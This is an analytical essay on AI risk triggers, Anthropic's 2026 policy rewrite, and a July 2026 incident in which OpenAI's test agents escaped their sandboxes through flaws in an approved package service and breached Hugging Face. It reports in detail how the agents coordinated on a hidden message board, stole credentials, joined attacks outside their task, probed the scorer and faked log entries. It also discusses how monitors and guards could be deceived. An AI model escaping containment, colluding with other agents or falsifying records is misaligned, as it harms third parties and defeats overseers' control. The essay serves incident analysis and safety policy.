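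A written commitment also settles who acts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they must share their decision with the board. Without such a rule, staff who find a dangerous capability a week before a planned release might have to argue about who can stop the release as well as whether to stop it.

Outsiders can compare a written threshold with the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's research threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR could be that specific because Anthropic had defined the threshold.

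The value of such a check depends on what the outsiders can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a separate review of the report's section on misalignment, or AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, but it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic was less open about its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable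 concern, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

The strongest reason to keep triggers is that they can stop a release before anyone is hurt. Monitoring may miss the first person who asks a model for help with a weapon, and backups can't undo any resulting deaths or injuries. If a developer can name a hazard this severe and test for it even roughly, waiting for an incident would be reckless.

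### Searching for hazards that aren't on the list

The developers know their lists are incomplete. In its original framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, and the 2025 version has a second tier of research categories for hazards that may later need triggers. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It must now also explain in its risk reports how it chooses which threats to assess.

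The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, places a broader duty on companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look systematically for other large-scale risks from their models, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, using what they know about those models, similar models and past incidents.

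A duty to search for hazards helps most when a company has missed one because nobody looked. It helps less if staff consider a hazard and wrongly dismiss it, or if the danger comes from a combination of ordinary abilities that nobody would test together. When the search finds a hazard, the company still needs a threshold, a test, a safeguard and enough time to apply the safeguard.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

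Anthropic substantially changed its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

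The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the stricter safeguards are mostly in the recommendations. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

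Anthropic now relies heavily on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains the dangers of Anthropic's models and why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic also stopped specifying exact safeguards for future models because it found this too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument, similar to a safety case, that a model is safe enough.

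In February Anthropic set itself the roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, though, and a company can choose goals it expects to meet.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until it matches their precautions. In other situations, it may pause but hasn't promised to.

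Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early commitments could include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful competitors were close to overtaking it. The new policy goes further, because Anthropic no longer has to invoke an exception to continue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter article by thezvi, reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps it had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. These steps suggest that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but outsiders can't tell from them when it will do so again.

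### Weak foresight and weak will

A trigger can fail because nobody knew enough, or because the people who knew chose not to act. Asking what a developer would have done with perfect foresight helps tell these apart. Suppose Anthropic had known when it adopted its February 2026 policy that it would reach its research threshold in November. Under that policy, it could still have continued unless one of the two situations applied. Better forecasting would have given it more time to prepare safeguards, but wouldn't have restored the promise to stop without them.

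*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a similar argument about the whole industry. It considers conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them. No company made these commitments, so none has broken them. A careful author in 2020 might also have required more serious deception before a pause than researchers have seen in tests. Still, people had discussed deceptive AI for years, so its absence from a list of threats can't explain why developers carried on.

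Some failures are harder to classify. A company that rewrites a threshold shortly before reaching it may have learned something, or it may want to avoid the consequences. In July 2026 Anthropic made its research threshold harder to reach by specifying that a steady overall rate of progress wouldn't meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Four months later Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold, which is some evidence that it hadn't made the change to avoid the consequences. However, it had less reason to avoid the announcement than under the old policy, because reaching the threshold no longer required it to pause by default.

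Competition may explain much of developers' reluctance to stop, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary promises wouldn't keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which fits his company's view that one developer can't safely stop alone. Regulation could help by applying the same trigger to every developer, but the regulator would still have to work out which hazards to name.

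Lack of will is also a problem in computer security. Verizon found that organizations had not fully fixed most of the flaws on the US government's short list, although the list specified exactly what to fix. An AI developer that replaced its triggers with monitoring and containment would need to know less about the next hazard, but it would still have to pay for the controls and accept the delays they caused.

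## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as typed commands. OpenAI already tracked cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, and both companies had access controls and monitoring, so the intrusion was an unplanned test of triggers and of the security designs that might supplement them.

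### From evaluation to intrusion

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters it uses on public products to measure the most its models could do. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research prototype that was trained to be highly persistent and never intended for release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model played a smaller part.

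Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. Agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They also used the service to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its infrastructure.

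Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found instead that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores.

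The second explanation is probably right, because Hugging Face had only partial logs of what the agents did and couldn't read their reasoning. The investigators' evidence was also limited, because they spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that air-accident investigators have.

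### Eight weeks of signals

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | One internal team knew, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what was happening |
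| 27 June | An alert showed something probing the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Staff took it offline, then rebuilt it and removed a shared credential |
| 7 July | | Staff resumed cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the breach of Hugging Face, then under way | |
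| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |

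The 27 June alert came within about a day of the agents first gaining administrator rights. Responders also got the diagnosis largely right, working out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. If that counts as detection, dwell time was about a day, but the time to contain was eight days because nobody stopped the run.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who responded on 5 July were unaware of the message board and its significance, although another team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. The leaders treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired the server. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

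OpenAI's account of its own detection has become less favourable over time. On 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows that the alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That criticism is fair, but better monitoring alone wouldn't have fixed the decision on 27 June.

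### How the defences performed

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Failed | Failed |
| Least privilege | Failed | Mostly failed |
| Blast radius | Large in research; products unaffected | Large, but with little known damage |
| Detection | Early alerts, poorly used | Within about two and a half days |
| Containment | Failed in June; slow on 19 July | Effective once staff acted |
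| Recovery | Inadequate on 7 July; more thorough after 20 July | Apparently sound |

**Boundary.** OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' direct route to the internet but connected them to Artifactory, a service that could reach it. The agents needed that service for their work, much as the accounting firm needs a mail server that strangers can reach. Repairing a single flaw in Artifactory wouldn't have been enough. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a corrected version list eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI. Hugging Face had a similar problem. It has to process datasets that strangers upload, and the agents got in with a malicious one.

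**Least privilege.** Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential. It let the agents leave files where others could read them, so they could set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. They later used the credential as a step towards administrator rights.

Hugging Face's worst mistake was similar. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes how a set-up error gave a shared account administrator rights over several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together). One stolen credential for that account gave access to all of them. noze concludes that the defences broke "on identities, not on code". This is overstated, because the agents needed unknown software flaws to get inside, but excessive permissions explain much of how far they spread. Narrower permissions did work in one place, when the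 system refused to let a GPT-5.6 agent that had taken over a Hugging Face machine read secrets elsewhere in the cluster.

**Blast radius.** In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face worker to having administrative access to several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a research cluster at OpenAI, which says its products and customer data were unaffected.

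Modal, a cloud company, did better. The agents took over one customer's application and used it as a base for the attack, but Modal says its platform and the isolation between customers held. Segmentation is meant to achieve this, although the agents were looking for a base and may not have tried hard to go further.

The agents did much less known damage at Hugging Face than their access allowed. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions, according to the summary Schneier quotes. The company found no tampering with public models or published software. The agents' narrow aim is probably a better explanation than the company's defences, because the agents could write to its private source code and could have tried to corrupt it. Chance may also have helped. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons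 Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

**Detection.** According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, after they had spent about two and a half days inside its systems. That is fast compared with Mandiant's 14-day median, but too slow for an intruder that needs 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several tools raised alerts during the attack, and nobody connected them in time or gave them a high enough priority. The agents also spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

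**Containment.** OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to the research cluster. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. There is no sign that the agents disabled the tool, but with a few more hours they might have had the chance.

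Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The precaution was wise because the agents had disguised their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Commercial AI models refused to help with the investigation because their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own hardware, and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

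OpenAI's first recovery was incomplete. When it resumed testing on 7 July, it had rebuilt Artifactory but was still running models that had trained while the unauthorized message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded models for probing their surroundings and using tools in unintended ways. Restoring a server from a clean copy can remove a human intruder's foothold, but it doesn't change habits stored in a model's weights. In the attack that followed, agents stored keys in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found those keys and used them to regain administrator rights.

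OpenAI's second recovery was broader. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, rebuilt the compromised cluster and locked away the prototype's weights. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload that used that family of models, but its inventory of its own models was incomplete, and six days later it found another version still in use.

### In what sense the hazard was unlisted

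OpenAI's lists included the general category of threat. The company tracked cyber capability as a potential source of severe harm, and ExploitGym existed to measure it. OpenAI had also designed the sandbox's network controls to prevent unauthorized outside connections.

Outside OpenAI, METR had already recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, which included escaping from a test environment, making up results and doing things the user didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An escape from a sandbox was therefore foreseeable, though its scale was harder to predict. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the intrusion "an absolutely wild incident" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

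OpenAI had not planned for the route the agents took, which ran through unknown flaws in a service it had approved. This was a new path within a known category, like the telephone call to the accounting firm's receptionist. By giving the approved service as little outside access as possible, a defender can guard against such paths without predicting them.

It also had not provided for cooperation between agents. Installing software and saving files were ordinary actions that became dangerous when thousands of agents shared the same storage. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. With proper isolation between agents, the developer should expect two to get online, but thousands may soon follow if those two can leave instructions for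 the rest.

Cooperation also changed what the agents did, in ways that a test of one agent working alone could not have revealed. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, often after writing that it was outside the scope of their task. Some agents persuaded others to run experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

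The setting exposes a weakness in triggers, which rely on tests that can themselves be dangerous. To measure its models accurately with ExploitGym, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, before it knew how dangerous the models were. A promise to protect a model before release doesn't cover a prototype that nobody plans to release. OpenAI does require safeguards during development for a model rated critical, but it needs tests like ExploitGym to assign the rating.

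The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, though by then it already understood the problem. But a test run with every safeguard on may not show what a model can do without them. The alternative is to test the model without them in an environment that is much harder to escape.

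Schneier compares the incident to the Internet worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Defenders in 1988 had almost no warning, but OpenAI had weeks. By 27 June its responders knew that agents were communicating without permission and using Artifactory to move around the network, but no rule required them to stop a run when both happened. The incident only partly supports the case against relying on lists. A short list of warning signs, with an instruction to stop when any of them appeared, would probably have prevented the breach. But nobody wrote that list before the signs appeared, and tighter limits on Artifactory would have helped even without it.

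### A design that expects compromised parts

OpenAI's August plan adopts much of the thinking behind assume breach. Its new research architecture allows for any single workload, service or machine being compromised, including through an unknown flaw. Risky code must run in an isolated virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, and outbound connections may go only to approved destinations. OpenAI is also adding decoys to reveal intruders and building tools that can halt a whole class of evaluations at once.

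The company plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly. This is a sensible way to find flaws before other agents do, but the attacking models will need strong containment too, since they will have the skills that caused the incident.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that these new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The extra computing and the pause are evidence that the company was willing to accept delay that August, but not that the controls work.

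OpenAI is also expanding its use of AI monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

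This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, because responders who had confirmed real misbehaviour couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. If it had covered the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule only covers stopping runs, and the Hugging Face breach followed a decision to restart. OpenAI says its new response protocol will specify who can approve restoring a system after an incident. It would be safer to also specify the evidence they need, such as proof that the agents' means of communication is gone and that the models no longer try to rebuild it.

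OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. But OpenAI studied this incident closely while improving its ability to recognize such behaviour, so catching this incident would be only weak evidence that the system would catch the next one.

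The claim also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the monitors check 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly page staff about 0.1% of them. Staff would receive 100 false pages a day, or about one every 14 minutes. Under the 30-minute rule, they would either pause a lot of legitimate research or get into the habit of clearing alerts quickly. Severe alerts may be much rarer, but OpenAI's report gives no rate.

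Monitors also depend on accurate records. OpenAI says that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to falsify their actions affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who identified faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The fakes were small, obvious experiments, and the agents had to set them up with actions that the transcripts recorded, so a monitor could have caught the preparation. A later model might fake entries more subtly or reveal less in its reasoning.

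The independent investigators couldn't settle these questions, because OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope of their work. OpenAI's August documents describe a plan it was still carrying out, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of its results. In a fairer trial, outsiders would test the monitor on recordings of incidents that weren't used to design it, mixed with thousands of ordinary runs, and count both the missed incidents and the false alarms. OpenAI could also stage an escape without warning the staff on call, to test whether they stop the run. They failed to do so on 27 June, even though the alert had worked.

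## The argument from computer security to AI safety, premise by premise

After the July intrusion, OpenAI began redesigning its research network on the assumption that any single part of it may be compromised. Whether other developers should do the same, and whether any of them could then do without triggers, depends on an argument by analogy. It has three premises:

1. Some serious AI hazards will be on no list.
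2. Designs that assume failure reduce the harm from unlisted attacks.
3. The conditions that make these designs work in computer security also hold for advanced AI.

The weak conclusion is that developers should add such designs to their triggers, and the strong one is that they should replace their triggers with them. The three premises alone don't establish the strong conclusion, because even if all three are true, triggers might still prevent harm that the designs would miss.

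*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) makes an early case for something like the weak conclusion. It argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its risks are hard to identify in full. It therefore advises developers to begin by organizing their safety work around functions, such as governance and protection against insiders, that help against both known and unknown risks. It also recommends a list, in the form of a database of attackers' methods, partly because a developer that plans by function may find it hard to set priorities or tell which threats it has covered.

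### Unlisted hazards and unplanned failures

The first premise is a forecast, so the evidence for it comes from past omissions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) claim in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that nobody recognized any of the new society-wide hazards of recent computer systems until the harm was done. Their examples are tracking people's online activity to sell advertising, and the effect on social media of algorithms that generate traffic. "Nobody" is too strong, since privacy campaigners were objecting to advertisers' tracking in the 1990s. This doesn't undermine the premise, because a campaigner's warning doesn't help a company that leaves the hazard off its own list. OpenAI likewise had made no provision for agents that cooperate.

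These cases make it likely that developers will miss something serious. They don't show how much of the total harm from AI will come from what developers miss, and the strong conclusion depends heavily on that.

Separate logins and offline backups clearly limit what an intruder can destroy, which supports the second premise, but good measurements of how much they save are scarce. These designs may also help less against complete surprises than against expected trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to "design basis" events, the worst that engineers have decided to plan for, from resilience to anything beyond them. Engineers often achieve the first with spare components and fault tolerance. The second is harder, and measures that help with it may cost more and make a system worse at handling expected failures. Maersk, for example, was prepared to lose one domain controller but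 not nearly all of them at once, and its recovery from NotPetya depended on one that a power cut happened to have taken offline.

### Anticipation, resilience and surprise

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, supplied much of the theory behind this kind of argument. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), his letter to American Scientist days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means trying to prevent evils before they occur. Resilience is "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". Wildavsky opposed the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against error. He argued that the evils that might occur are endless, and that a society that spends its resources guarding against all of them has less left to deal with the one that arrives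 and makes fewer mistakes to learn from.

Yet he conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and countering the rest as they occurred. That is close to the weak conclusion, with triggers for the most dangerous hazards and resilience for the others.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) leans further towards resilience. It accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that learning to recover from errors is usually better. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of this and other books, says that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it.

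This rule leaves out whether anyone could recover. If an AI model might cause a catastrophe that nobody can predict and that would leave nobody able to respond, the rule recommends resilience, which would be useless. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Needing to anticipate such difficulties doesn't make them easier to predict, though a planner can sometimes foresee an unrecoverable loss, such as the theft of a model's weights, without foreseeing how it will happen.

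Wildavsky's theory also requires somebody to bear the harm from errors. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A company that designs its network so that an intruder can take one laptop but not the rest sacrifices its own laptop, but when an AI developer learns from a failed experiment, someone else may bear the harm, as Hugging Face did in July. Short objects that adding up everyone's harms and benefits ignores this unfairness. He also doubts that companies' short-term interests usually fit the kind of trial and error that makes people safer.

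Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, defined security in *Cybersecurity and National Policy* (2010) as "the absence of unmitigatable surprise". On this definition, an organization can be secure without preventing every surprise, provided it can limit the harm. Geer advised the United States to aim to absorb risk instead of avoiding it, which meant assuming that opponents had already penetrated its systems and being able to operate in a degraded state.

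Stanford CIS (2015), a research centre on internet law, quotes a speech in which Geer said he wanted the time between failures to be infinite where he had no mitigation, and the time to repair to be zero where he had one. He was still "searching for prediction" because he wanted to prevent the failures he couldn't mitigate.

Whether a system is secure under the definition depends on what counts as mitigation. US data-breach laws require companies to notify people whose data they have lost, and Geer remarks that such a law creates a form of security if notification is enough mitigation. A letter might help the accounting firm's client watch for fraud, but it wouldn't make his tax return secret again. If every response counted as mitigation, no surprise would be unmitigatable and the definition would exclude nothing. A developer that says it can mitigate a hazard should therefore say how much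 harm would remain.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar ideas to AI using a model in which a system is working properly, in error, safely failed or unsafely failed. For example, a train whose computer has stored a wrong speed is in error. If the train halts as a result, it has failed safely, and if it crashes, it has failed unsafely. Engineers can prevent errors, correct them before they cause a failure, or steer failures towards the safe state. In this model, resilience is recovery from an unsafe failure.

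They judge that developers understand AI too poorly to rely mainly on preventing errors. They propose resilience as a key response to AI that is good enough and cheap enough to displace human workers. But they write that resilience is "not directly applicable" to systems whose failure would be existential or irreversible. For those systems, they suggest using resilience techniques to provide early warning and detect near misses. Like Wildavsky and Geer, they would not have developers rely on recovery alone for irreversible harm.

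### Harm that nobody can undo

The third premise requires that the people who defend against AI hazards can undo harm, isolate parts of a system, keep their monitors working, act in time, recall copies, and learn from small failures before a large one occurs.

The objection from irreversibility is that computer security relies on backups, and there is no backup for a person harmed or killed with an AI model's help. This is correct but exaggerates the difference between the two fields. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm, and people were stealing secrets long before anyone worried about advanced AI. Security engineers deal with such losses partly by prevention, for example by deleting old tax returns or keeping them off the network.

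Defenders can also limit irreversible harm while it is still accumulating. If an AI agent is emailing a hospital's patient records to strangers, stopping it after 50 records doesn't help those 50 patients, but it protects the rest. Least privilege might have limited the leak to 50 records even if nobody had noticed it.

A contagious virus is harder to deal with, because it continues to spread after the developer has ended its maker's access to the model. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to recover. For hazards like these, the condition fails and developers have to prevent the harm, so they must recognize the danger beforehand. The strong conclusion therefore fails for the worst hazards, because their harm is irreversible, but the weak conclusion still holds.

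### Isolating a model and recalling it

A company can divide its network by blocking connections, but it may not know everything that depends on an AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that fluent AI will become so embedded in social life that nobody can say where the system ends. A hospital might use a model to summarize patients' notes, and its supplier might use the same model to manage drug deliveries, without either knowing about the other. A fault in the model could then disrupt both at once.

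In *A Rubicon*, Geer calls this spreading trouble "cascade failure" and compares stopping it to stopping a forest fire, which requires clearing the ground ahead of the flames. He supported a US Senate bill to run the most critical infrastructure by analogue, disconnected means. He also warns that spare copies help against random breakdowns but make things worse against an intelligent attacker, because every copy has the same weakness.

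Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents to pay their invoices. If they all use one model, a trick that works on it threatens all 1,000. If they divide equally among five unrelated models, the same trick may threaten only 200. Having a second copy of the same model check each payment would add little protection, because the trick would probably work on both copies. Still, Geer sympathized with organizations that keep their systems almost identical because they can't otherwise manage them consistently.

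Security doesn't fully satisfy this condition either. In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, Geer describes the CrowdStrike outage as one of the extreme events that growing interdependence can produce. Developers have more control over isolation before release than after, because they own the networks where they train and test their models. OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July because of connections OpenAI had chosen to allow, and it could allow fewer. After release, thousands of customers make those choices separately.

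Recall depends on how the developer released the model. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw or repair it for everyone at once, which is easier than repairing 8 million crashed computers. It can't withdraw weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that distillation, which uses a powerful model to train a weaker one, can copy many of the powerful model's capabilities without access to its weights. The weaker model can be small enough to run on one modest computer, so restricting access to large data centres wouldn't necessarily stop it.

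The usual reply is that nobody can recall a computer virus either, so defenders fix the flaws it exploits, and people could similarly protect likely targets from a dangerous model. This reply is strongest for cyberattacks, where a software supplier can patch millions of machines, and much weaker for attacks on people's bodies.

Recall may also be possible but too disruptive to use. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to write its summaries, switching off the model could harm patients. Geer warns that once people depend on an algorithm they can't question, going back will be difficult, if it is possible at all. A developer that wants to keep recall usable should ask its customers to practise working without the model.

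### Monitors that a model might deceive

An intruder may try to avoid or disable an alarm, but the accounting firm's own software doesn't normally try to mislead the administrator. An AI model might try to get around an alarm and mislead the administrator, and it might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Geer thinks it prudent to assume that algorithms will learn to lie to people. He would never trust a machine-learning system unless people could usefully examine the reasons for its decisions.

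Bloomfield and Rushby put much of their hope in guards, separate components that check what an AI system does. But they call guarding infeasible for AI with general intelligence at or above human level. One difficulty is that a guard needs its own picture of the world to judge whether an action is harmful. A very capable model may understand the world differently, so the guard may not recognize what the model is doing.

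Some restrictions limit harm without anyone having to know whether an AI agent is honest. Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies, and the company's bank refuses payments above a total of $1,000 a day. The agent can't raise the limit by giving a persuasive explanation. It could still waste $1,000 every day or persuade an employee to make a larger payment, and the limit wouldn't show the company what the agent intends.

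Monitors that interpret a model's behaviour provide less certain protection. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards outside the model because independent guards of a different kind offer more assurance, though they still call that assurance modest. A developer that uses one of its models to monitor another gains less assurance if it trained both on similar data, since the two models may miss the same things. As with the accounting firm's monitoring server, the aim is to make a dishonest model defeat several different defences at once. This condition holds fairly well for simple external limits, but less reliably as models improve and monitors have to judge subtler behaviour.

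### When defenders have too little time

The speed objection is that an AI system could do its damage before a person had read the alert. Automatic defence is the obvious remedy, but Geer is wary of it. He lists three ways to deal with the growing risk from interdependent software: pause to find and remove existing risks, make failures infinitely rare, or repair them instantly. He suspects that the third is circular, because instant repair would have to work without people and could itself run out of control. A developer that gave an AI system the power to stop other AI systems would likewise have to worry about errors in that system.

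Stopping is usually simpler than repairing, however, and defenders can also slow an attack down. Suppose a rogue agent controls one machine and the number it controls doubles every ten minutes. If people take two hours to stop it, it will control 4,096 machines by then. If short-lived credentials and limits on connections slow the doubling to once an hour, it will control only four after the same two hours.

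This reply works only if the limits are in place beforehand and the harm grows in steps. It doesn't help if the agent's first action is to publish a secret. Bloomfield and Rushby also worry about harms that develop slowly, such as creeping unemployment, which people may find hard to recognize or organize a response to. Defenders have plenty of time to respond to such harms but may not agree that they should.

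### What small failures can teach

Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown in small doses to stay able to cope with surprises. Security teams get many chances to do this. Verizon's latest annual study alone covered more than 22,000 breaches, and most organizations survive theirs. An AI developer might get less practice before a disaster, because a new model could have abilities that no earlier model had.

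A long run without disaster is weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers release 1,000 models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release carries the same independent risk, that record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 0.3% per release. At 100 releases a year, a 0.3% risk would mean a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe each year. Models also change, so 1,000 safe releases may be weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

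Short makes a related criticism of Wildavsky, who inferred that because society was becoming safer, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that the improvement came partly from better monitoring, which governments had often introduced in anticipation of trouble. Resilience therefore depends partly on earlier foresight. Geer is even less optimistic about complex systems, and expects most days to get better and better but some to be worse than any before.

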